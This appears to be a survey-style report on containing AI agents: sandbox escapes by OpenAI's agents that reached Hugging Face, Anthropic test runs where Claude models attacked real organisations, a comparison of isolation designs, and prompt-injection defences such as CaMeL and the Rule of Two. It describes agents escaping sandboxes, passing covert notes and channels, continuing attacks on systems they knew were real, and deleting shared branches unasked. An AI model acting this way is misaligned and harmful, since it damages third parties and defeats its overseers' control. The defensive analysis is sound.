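METR and Redwood Research could not determine how much OpenAI's safeguards were to blame, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the damage or OpenAI's own investigation. It covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning between 7 and 13 July.

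### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, removed Artifactory from the research containers and required every run in that environment to use a microVM. By 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model. Fortune (2026) reported a two-week pause in AI training. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The technical report sets out a longer plan in four parts.

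| Part | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Security | Virtual machines for high-risk code; no direct or indirect internet access for it beyond a controlled cache; two separate layers of network limits; regular attacks on the sandboxes by OpenAI's own models |
| Monitoring | Automatic review of models' reasoning and actions in training and tests; alerts to staff at any hour for the most serious cases |
| Alignment | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely; training to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents |
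| Incident response | Set triggers for raising an alarm; clear rules on which teams respond and who may stop or restart a run |

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test, and future incidents may look different.

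The alert on 27 June did not lead to action and the run continued by default, so ensuring that staff act on alerts matters at least as much as better detection. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also wants software that automatically ends a test if nobody responds.

### What other laboratories found

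OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the runs took place in environments supplied by Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Claude was told that the environments had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude could reach outside systems without first breaking out of the test environment.

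In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, thinking a fictional company would install it. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole and used. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

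The third model, which was unreleased, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but admits that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

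Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and contrasted its open connection with the zero-day that OpenAI's models had used. That contrast is fair for the sandbox but less convincing for the models, since Opus 4.7 kept attacking systems that it knew were real. A month later, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were not "operational issues alone" and also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

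On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape, and a faulty network setting cannot explain it. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed break-ins during its own testing, according to Axios.

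Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a model's escape attempts before the command runs, and it has moved its riskier internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It asks outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox is sealed and the task can be solved. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as not to use the internet, because these still apply if someone has left the connection open. Claude had instead been told that it had no internet access, which was false and led it to doubt what it saw.

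## Isolation designs compared

Every sandbox relies on software to isolate the code inside it from the host. Engineers call this software the trusted code because a flaw in it can let the sandboxed code out. Designs with less trusted code give an attacker less to exploit, but they usually also limit what an agent can use. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* describes a sandbox as "an enforceable contract around one execution" and warns that sandboxing code doesn't prove it is safe.

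*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against one another on a shared benchmark, so a comparison has to start from how each design works.

### Restricted languages and WebAssembly

A restricted language leaves out the operations that would reach the host. This is secure only if none of the operations it permits give code another way to reach the host, which is feasible to ensure for Limnoria's arithmetic but proved impossible for pysandbox. The code runs inside an existing program, so there is no kernel or container to start. But an agent cannot install a library, run a compiler or start another program unless someone has built that ability into the language.

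WebAssembly allows much more. A developer compiles a program into instructions for a virtual machine with its own block of memory and no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. To do either, the program must call a function provided by the surrounding software. The trusted code consists of those functions and the runtime, which translates the instructions for the real processor and keeps the program within its memory.

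shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) complains that people describe containers, microVMs and WebAssembly modules alike as "isolated", although they have different boundaries and fail in different ways. A WebAssembly module usually has no operating system of its own, so ordinary Linux programs won't run in it until someone adapts them. That suits a small script better than an agent that has to build and test somebody's project.

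### Limits set by the operating system

Coding agents normally run command-line tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user", according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. An operating system can remove some of those permissions before a tool starts.

On Linux, seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make, and Landlock restricts which files and network ports it can use. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, which can leave out the user's other folders. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks a program's actions against a list of rules. The host's kernel enforces all of these limits, so they work only if the kernel and the rules have no serious flaws.

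Seccomp's strictest mode allows a process only to read and write through connections that are already open, and to exit. The kernel kills the process if it tries anything else. In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh used this mode to confine zlib, a common compression library. The trusted program sends data to a separate process containing zlib and reads back the compressed version. They think the rule is simple enough that the kernel probably enforces it correctly.

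Even this was awkward to set up, because programs make forbidden system calls when they load shared libraries or request memory. Kelly and Fuh had to build everything into one file and supply their own memory allocator. A coding agent could not work under such a rule, because it constantly opens files and starts programs.

The strict mode also leaks. Many Linux systems let a program read the clock without a system call, and if the program crashes, the kernel may pass a copy of its memory to a crash-reporting tool outside the sandbox. A hijacked library can also return false results. Kelly and Fuh judge the design better at preventing vandalism than at stopping every leak. The design also depends on the library not being malicious to begin with, because a malicious one can run code before the limits take effect.

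Products for programmers use looser rules. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux, and Anthropic says both add little delay. Some commands don't work in the sandbox, so a program outside it determines whether each command runs inside. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection, or a user who approves a request without reading it, can cause that program to run a command with no sandbox.

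Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. The survey describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to propose and test ways around such a list. In tests on 1,709 lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on which kinds of bypass were counted.

### Containers

A container combines several of these limits. Its processes have their own files, network and list of running programs, and the operating system caps their memory and processor time. The trusted code includes the host's kernel and the runtime, the program that sets up the container. Marchand and colleagues cite surveys that list more than 200 vulnerabilities across container software.

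Leaky Vessels (CVE-2024-21626) was a flaw in runc, a common container runtime. Runc accidentally left a reference to a host folder open to the container, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. Runc's developers have fixed the flaw, but any agent sandbox built on runc inherits flaws of this kind.

Containers start quickly because they don't boot a new kernel, and most Linux software runs in them unchanged. Marchand and colleagues say so many open-source agents use Docker because of its performance and compatibility. Containers work less well for an agent that has to build or start containers itself, because access to the host's Docker service defeats the sandbox.

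An article on Docker's website argues that sharing a kernel was acceptable when developers "knew what was inside" their containers, but that coding agents don't fit this model. The article also promotes Docker Sandboxes, the company's product for agents. Careful configuration still makes a large difference. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened runc or gVisor containers. The security company Escape sponsored the article, and one of its researchers wrote it.

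### gVisor

gVisor answers a sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker normally has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw that those few calls can reach. The trusted code is gVisor itself and the part of the host's kernel that it uses.

The extra step takes time. In a 2019 study, Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so the file-opening figure is probably out of date. Tasks that make many system calls still slow down the most. Building a large program, for example, involves opening thousands of files, while a long calculation makes few system calls and hardly slows down.

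gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary software to run. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, offer a demonstration on the project's blog. They ran three different agents, the language models behind them and a chat server for the agents to meet in, all in gVisor sandboxes. Each agent had its own sandbox and its own set of abilities, so taking over one agent would not automatically give an attacker the others' tools.

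In the claude.ai chat service, Claude's code runs in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Each session's storage is deleted when the session ends. This design limits the possible damage, but it also leaves Claude without a lasting workspace or access to the files on the user's computer.

### Virtual machines, full-sized and small

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and processor features prevent that kernel from accessing the host's memory. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel is therefore still confined to it. According to The Stack, the code must then escape through the virtualisation software, which includes the simulated storage and networking devices.

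On a Linux host, the trusted code is KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, together with a program that simulates the devices. QEMU, the usual choice, can simulate many kinds of hardware. Firecracker simulates only the few devices that a server program needs. In a 2020 paper, Agache and colleagues at Amazon reported that a Firecracker microVM started running its user's program within 125 milliseconds and needed less than 5 MB of memory beyond what was used inside it. One host could start up to 150 microVMs a second.

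These figures remove much of the old objection that virtual machines are too slow and bulky for short tasks. MicroVMs are still less convenient than containers. The host must support hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud machines don't offer, and an agent that needs a Windows desktop needs a fuller virtual machine with a display. Each added feature, such as the display, increases the amount of trusted code. In Dinaburg's QEMU experiment, the agent found one flaw that it could have used if the virtual machine had had a display attached.

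Undoing an agent's mistakes can also be slow if the sandbox must save a complete copy of its state each time. DeltaBox, a research system described in the survey, saves only what has changed, so saving or restoring takes a few milliseconds.

Claude Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside a full virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to make exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop to the host and left only the code that the agent executes in the virtual machine.

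It moved local tool servers to the host as well, because updates to the virtual machine broke them and because some of them needed databases on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the first change almost harmless, since the virtual machine still confines the code. The second is a larger concession, because a tool server on the host normally has the user's full permissions.

### Separate hardware

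Virtual machines on the same computer can communicate through the processor they share. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked agents in separate microVMs to exchange made-up secrets without a network connection or a shared file they could write to. The agents did this through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both microVMs used.

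The agents were cooperating and had been told to find such a channel, so the test doesn't show that one customer's code can read another's secrets this way. The result matters more to a laboratory that needs its agents to work independently, as OpenAI did in July.

Separate computers remove this channel. The code that must be trusted is then whatever connects the computers. An air gap (no network connection) leaves very little of that code. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for a hardware-enforced, air-gapped hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) with fail-safes modelled on those of nuclear power plants. Few developers could work this way, because the agent cannot fetch documentation and someone has to carry every file in and every result out.

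### The network and credentials as a second boundary

Controlling where the code can send data and which keys the code can use protects customer data that is already in the sandbox. Even a perfect barrier around the host does not protect that data.

The simplest rule is to block all outbound network traffic. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after an agent used a misconfigured name-lookup server to contact an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, and OpenAI says it will keep that rule until its safeguards justify a looser one. The rule hampers any task that needs current information or an online service.

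An allowlist keeps some of that usefulness, but it permits more than it appears to. Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which meant it also allowed uploads to any customer's account. After a leak through that connection, Anthropic came to think of approving a domain as granting access to every function available there.

A proxy can examine each request instead of only its destination. Anthropic put one inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents, similarly checks web requests rather than clicks, because any change to a website has to reach the site's servers as a request.

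The proxy then becomes trusted code, and it is often the newest and least tested part. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and its virtual-machine software have been dependable while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed, and it concludes that the layer developers build themselves is the weakest.

Established software can fail too. OpenAI's agents were looking for weaknesses in the company's own defences when they found a critical remote code execution flaw (CVE-2026-111497, severity 9.2) in Brotli, a compression library from Google. Envoy, a popular proxy, was among the programs that needed a patch. Kelly and Fuh would run a job like compression in its own process, so that a flaw in the library does not give an attacker control of the whole proxy.

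Keeping secrets outside the sandbox protects them even when the network rule fails. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited session token that can be cancelled separately. Vercel's firewall adds a key only after a request has left the microVM. In both designs, hostile code cannot steal the user's own credentials, but it may still use the session's permissions, so these need to be narrow.

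### Why package installation keeps reopening the network

An agent asked to draw a chart may need a charting library, which depends on other libraries that have their own dependencies. The installer works out which packages are needed during installation, so the operator can rarely list them in advance. Letting the sandbox contact a public registry is an easy solution, but it carries a risk because anyone can publish a package there, and installing a package often runs code from it.

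A sandbox with a package proxy can install packages while connecting only to the proxy. The proxy fetches from the internet whichever packages the sandboxed code requests. If a flaw also lets that code choose the address the proxy contacts, the code can use the proxy as a general internet connection.

OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through Artifactory. Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that this was the only exit they were allowed. The Stack reported, based on OpenAI's early disclosures, that the sandbox design was not the problem. The later technical report weakens that defence, since two agents also gained root access to the virtual machines hosting their sandboxes.

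Operators can avoid the problem by installing packages before the agent starts and then cutting the connection. They can also copy approved packages into a store with no route to the internet. Either way, an agent that needs an unexpected library has to wait for a person or a separate system to add it. Someone also has to keep the packages up to date, or the sandbox will end up with versions that have known flaws.

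Packages are the most obvious reason to make an exception to a network block, but programs also send measurements to monitoring services, write logs and check logins. In tests that OpenAI ran before it resumed training, agents found routes to the internet through flaws in services that do these jobs. One test assumed that an agent had already taken over a host. The agent used a connection allowed by the firewall to get to a part of the measurement service that was supposed to be blocked, then made the service fetch an outside address. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement "an offline world", which supplies locally whatever the agents used to need the internet for.

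### Why two layers may be worth only one

Suppose a sandbox has two layers of protection, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts (1/100 × 1/100). If every failure instead comes from a service that both layers depend on, they always fail together, once in 100 attempts.

Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If the shared service causes half of each layer's failures, it brings down both layers once in 200 attempts, and coinciding independent failures add very little to that. The second layer therefore only halves the risk instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

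The difference matters more when there are many attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, a sandbox that fails once in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once, while one that fails once in 100 is almost certain to fail. The risk from real attacks is higher than this, because an agent that finds a hole can use it again and tell other agents about it, as OpenAI's agents did.

In OpenAI's case, the shared service was Artifactory. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a new requirement that compromising a single task or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. According to its technical report, OpenAI now applies one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding group of servers.

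When a container uses seccomp and Landlock, the same kernel enforces all three layers. Seccomp and Landlock make many kernel flaws harder to reach, but a flaw that is still reachable can defeat all three layers at once. A virtual machine adds a separate kernel, though its network traffic may still pass through the host's kernel, the route PwnEscape used.

Late patching can undermine several layers in the same way. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

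### The reported cases set against the designs

Nobody has rerun most of the reported attacks against other designs, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each attack worked.

| Case | Boundary that failed | Design that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| pysandbox, 2013 | Restricted language | Separate process with operating-system limits |
| MathGPT, 2023 | None: the code ran beside the API key | Container without the key, with a time limit |
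| Auto-GPT, 2023 | Container that could change its own start-up file | Container with that file out of reach |
| Anthropic's Filesystem server, 2025 | Folder check in the server's code | Container holding only the allowed folders |
| ChatGPT and AgentCore name lookups, 2025–26 | Network rule | No lookups of outside domains |
| Cursor and other coding agents, 2026 | Trusted programs outside the sandbox ran the agent's files | One virtual machine around both the agent and those programs |
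| DuneSlide in Cursor, 2026 | Operating-system limits that the model could widen | Virtual machine with only the project folder attached |
| SharedRoot in Claude Cowork, 2026 | Virtual machine connected to the whole disk | Virtual machine with only the chosen folder attached |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Package proxy, and the container around the agent | Packages installed in advance, with no egress |
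| Anthropic's test runs, 2026 | None: the internet connection was open | No egress, checked before each run |
| Dinaburg's QEMU test, 2026 | Full virtual machine | Possibly Firecracker, which held in a shorter list of attempts |
| Vercel certificate leak, 2026 | Allowlist | No egress |
| PwnEscape, 2026 | Host's kernel under the microVM | Separate hardware for each customer |

In most of these cases the kernel or the virtual-machine software worked as intended, and the code got out through a connection, a shared file or a badly written rule. Replacing a container with a microVM would not have blocked ChatGPT's name lookups, and AgentCore already used microVMs. An operator with a limited budget should probably check what is attached to the sandbox before buying a stronger one.

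### Whether an ordinary virtual machine is still enough

Schneier said of containing an agent in a virtual machine, "It won't work." Dinaburg's own claim is narrower and covers only off-the-shelf virtual machines and agents that are good at hacking. His evidence for that claim is strong, because updating the software did not stop the escapes.

The conditions favoured the agent, which had many hours, internet access and a person to restart the host after crashes. An operator who investigated the first crash might have stopped the agent at that point. The host's protections against processor flaws were also switched off, but the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable to help.

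Dinaburg recommends Firecracker, whose minimal virtual machines remove many targets but still run on the same kernel. In his last round, the agent combined four flaws. One was in QEMU and one was in a networking library that QEMU used, and Firecracker contains neither. The other two were in KVM, the part of the kernel that Firecracker also uses.

PwnEscape soon confirmed that this matters. It came about a month after Firecracker had withstood a similar test, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*. OpenAI's October account also describes agents escaping from virtual machines that the company had hardened. OpenAI's headline finding and PwnEscape prove that such escapes are possible, but neither gives a success rate.

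A patched virtual machine still looks like a reasonable barrier for a less capable model or a task that lasts a few minutes, but it should be one of several layers for a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6-Cyber. A minimal design such as Firecracker is the better choice for that layer, provided the operator also installs kernel fixes quickly and keeps the network controls where a model that escapes the virtual machine cannot reach them.

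Dinaburg also suggests limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time. A search that takes 12 hours is much harder if the operator deletes the machine after one hour. This works only if the agent cannot leave notes for the next run. OpenAI's agents left such notes in the names of folders on Artifactory.

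## Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools: the Rule of Two and CaMeL

Suppose an email assistant runs in a Firecracker microVM on a fully patched host. A stranger sends its owner an email containing a prompt injection, and the assistant forwards the owner's private messages to the stranger. The microVM doesn't prevent this, because the assistant is supposed to read and send email. Network rules have the same limit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible-looking email containing stolen data.

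### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave the name "lethal trifecta" to a dangerous combination, in which an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The attacker can trick such an agent into fetching the private data and sending it to them.

An email tool may supply all three abilities by itself, since the inbox is private, anyone can send messages to it, and the agent can reply. GitHub's MCP server had the same problem. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. He advises people who connect their own tools to avoid combining the three abilities at all.

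Companies usually remove the ability to send data out, because an agent can remain useful without it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approves of it because the limits are fixed rules that an attacker can't bypass by persuading a model. Even in this mode, a prompt injection can still reach ChatGPT and make its answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

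### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties must not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Property C is broader than Willison's version, so it also covers an agent that can delete files but cannot send anything.

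Meta applies the rule to an assistant that summarises a user's email and sends replies. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, but then it could not summarise the rest of the inbox. Removing B would mean running it without the user's real data, for example in a test environment, which would defeat the purpose of the product. The natural choice is to restrict C, so that the assistant can read and summarise everything but can send new email only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

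Even that restriction can leave a gap. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork from May 2026. The agent could send seemingly harmless emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could load images from outside websites, so opening one could leak download links to the user's files. The developer has to find every route by which data can leave, and it is easy to miss one, as had already happened with ChatGPT's name lookups.

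The rule applies to a session, so an agent can change which properties it has partway through a task. It might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before receiving that data. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or the spread of spam. The rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because their goal did not come from untrusted text.

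### How CaMeL handles a request

The Rule of Two treats all data in a session alike. If an agent has read one hostile email, the rule restricts everything it sends afterwards, including text the user dictated. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps a separate record for each piece of data. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind.

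CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which suggested dividing an assistant's work between two language models. One, the planner, takes the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never receives emails, web pages or other outside text. The other, the reader, processes that text but has no tools.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

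1. The planner writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the latest email, has the reader find Bob's address in it, and sends that address a reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program. Like Limnoria's calculator, it works through the parsed code itself instead of calling eval. It fetches the email and records where the text came from.
3. The reader returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address, and records that it came from the email.
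4. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it checks a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The planner wrote the subject and body from the user's request, but the address came from an email. If Bob is a known contact, the reminder goes out. If not, the user decides.

If the email contains a prompt injection, the injection cannot add a step that forwards the inbox, because the planner finished the program before the email was opened. It can still make the reader return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that Willison's original design had no protection against this. CaMeL's policy check protects against it because the attacker's address is not a known contact.

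The "capabilities" in CaMeL's name are the records attached to each value. They cover both the value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). For example, the details of a calendar event might be readable only by the user and the people invited. A policy can then stop the agent from sending those details to anyone else, even if the recipient's address is trustworthy. Another policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

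The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* traces the idea to information-flow control, a branch of computer security from the 1970s that regulates where each kind of data may go.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use *AgentDojo*, a benchmark for which Debenedetti was also the lead researcher. It contains 629 security tests and 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email, paying bills and booking travel. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL's published GPT-4o results with their own run of an undefended agent.

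| | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when nobody was attacking. During attacks it did slightly better than that agent, because the injections hardly affected it. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In tests with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL, against 6.3 seconds with no defence.

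Later tests also found that CaMeL gave strong protection but left many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence of the same name, tested CaMeL through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49. In 22 of the others, the planner's program did not do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. A better model would help less with the at least 17 legitimate tasks that the policies blocked.

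*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates the loss in task success caused by CaMeL's policies from the loss caused by its two-model design. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 runs with its policies on, about half its rate with them off. A few attacks got through with the policies off, and none did with them on.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached a score of zero on AgentDojo with a much simpler defence than CaMeL, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool's output. Their system still completed 74.1% of the tasks, and they concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than a score of zero, because a more persuasive injection might get past the filter but cannot change a program that the planner has already finished.

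### When the plan depends on the data

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance, such as doing whatever a colleague's email requests or fixing code whose error message nobody has seen yet. CaMeL's planner has to commit to a program before the email is read or the error message appears.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) consider fixed plans a serious limit on general-purpose agents, since even a missing library can break one. They add that AgentDojo hides the problem because only six of its 97 tasks need a new plan or policy partway through. CaMeL could therefore complete a smaller share of tasks in everyday use than in these tests.

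One response is to write a plan with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes instructions for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan was 213 lines long, compared with 52 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. With leading models, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of an unrestricted one on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. This is still a large loss, although the result is surprisingly good for a planner that cannot see the screen.

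Better models may reduce the loss. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures still came from committing to a plan before seeing the data.

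Xiang and colleagues would let the agent revise its plan and have another model approve each revision. The approving model would see only a short, structured description of the change, not the email or web page that prompted it. This would make more tasks possible but give up CaMeL's strongest guarantee, because outside text could again influence the plan. They accept that risk to get a useful agent. For an assistant with access to a bank account, CaMeL's fixed plan seems the better choice, even if some requests fail.

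### Who writes the policies

CaMeL requires someone to write and maintain a policy for every tool that could do harm. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. It also worries Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system confusing. The policies also don't transfer easily. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison partly because CaMeL's policies were written for a particular benchmark.

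A language model could write the policies instead. Progent, another defence, has a model turn each user's request into a policy that allows only what the task needs. *ROPE* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini on the AgentDyn benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 14.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn includes long tasks where the agent must adapt its plan and follow helpful instructions from third parties.

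ROPE uses a more general rule. A sensitive detail, such as the account that receives a payment, must come from the user, a source the user has authorised, or the user's own trusted records. Such a rule needs less rewriting for each new tool, but someone still has to decide which details are sensitive and which records to trust.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the planner gets an explanation and writes a new version. The planner has read no outside text at that point, so an attacker cannot influence the new version. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo's tools. Most of the rest depend on facts known only during the task,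 such as who can open a shared file.

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, CaMeL prompts the user for approval, and users who see too many prompts start approving everything. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) suggests that strict policies can reduce the number of prompts, because an action that passes a reliable check needs no approval. This works only for actions the policies cover, and the paper's own policies blocked some legitimate tasks.

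Garby and colleagues let the planner mark in advance which untrusted data the program may act on. Their agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, an attacker had replaced the contents of a file, and the user then asked the agent to read the file and make the payment it described. Tracking the data's origin could not prevent this, because the user had told the agent to trust the file.

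### Where the tracking fails

The interpreter has to track every way one value can affect another, but Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL does this. CaMeL updates a variable's record when a line of the program changes the variable, but skipping a line can also reveal information. If the program skips the line only when an account balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, yet its record doesn't list the account. They also found that CaMeL could leak a secret gradually by retrying after its policies blocked an attempt.

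Randori is built on a small programming language designed for this kind of tracking. A computer-checked proof shows that programs in the language cannot leak in these ways if developers label the data correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The proof allows exceptions that the planner marks, and the two attacks succeeded through those exceptions.

Records can also get lost when one agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its request to another, and the second agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. A prompt injection in the database could therefore change the second agent's plan. Their fix sends data separately from instructions, with its record attached.

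On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across models without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy for each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Without any defence, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into GPT-5.5's score, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

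Simpler origin rules can have gaps too. Anthropic restricted Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that came from the user or a search, so that an injection could not make it send out data in an address it had composed. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had closed the gap by stopping the tool from following those links.

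False information can also lead an agent to follow a path already in its plan. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get their agent to click through to an attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model to check the first one's output, but found attacks that could defeat each check.

They had left out CaMeL's policies because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. A policy for an email tool, by contrast, can check the recipient. Shell commands probably pose the same difficulty, since one command can start a program that does almost anything. A coding agent would therefore still need a sandbox around its commands, even if CaMeL controlled its other tools.

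## How far a model's permissions should be restricted

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from an internal log of cases where agents took more initiative than anyone wanted. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work within a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

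No hostile text was involved, so CaMeL's records of where data came from would not have helped. A sandbox would not have helped either if it let the agent use the server for its normal work. Someone still has to decide which actions an agent may take and who checks the dangerous ones.

### The main positions

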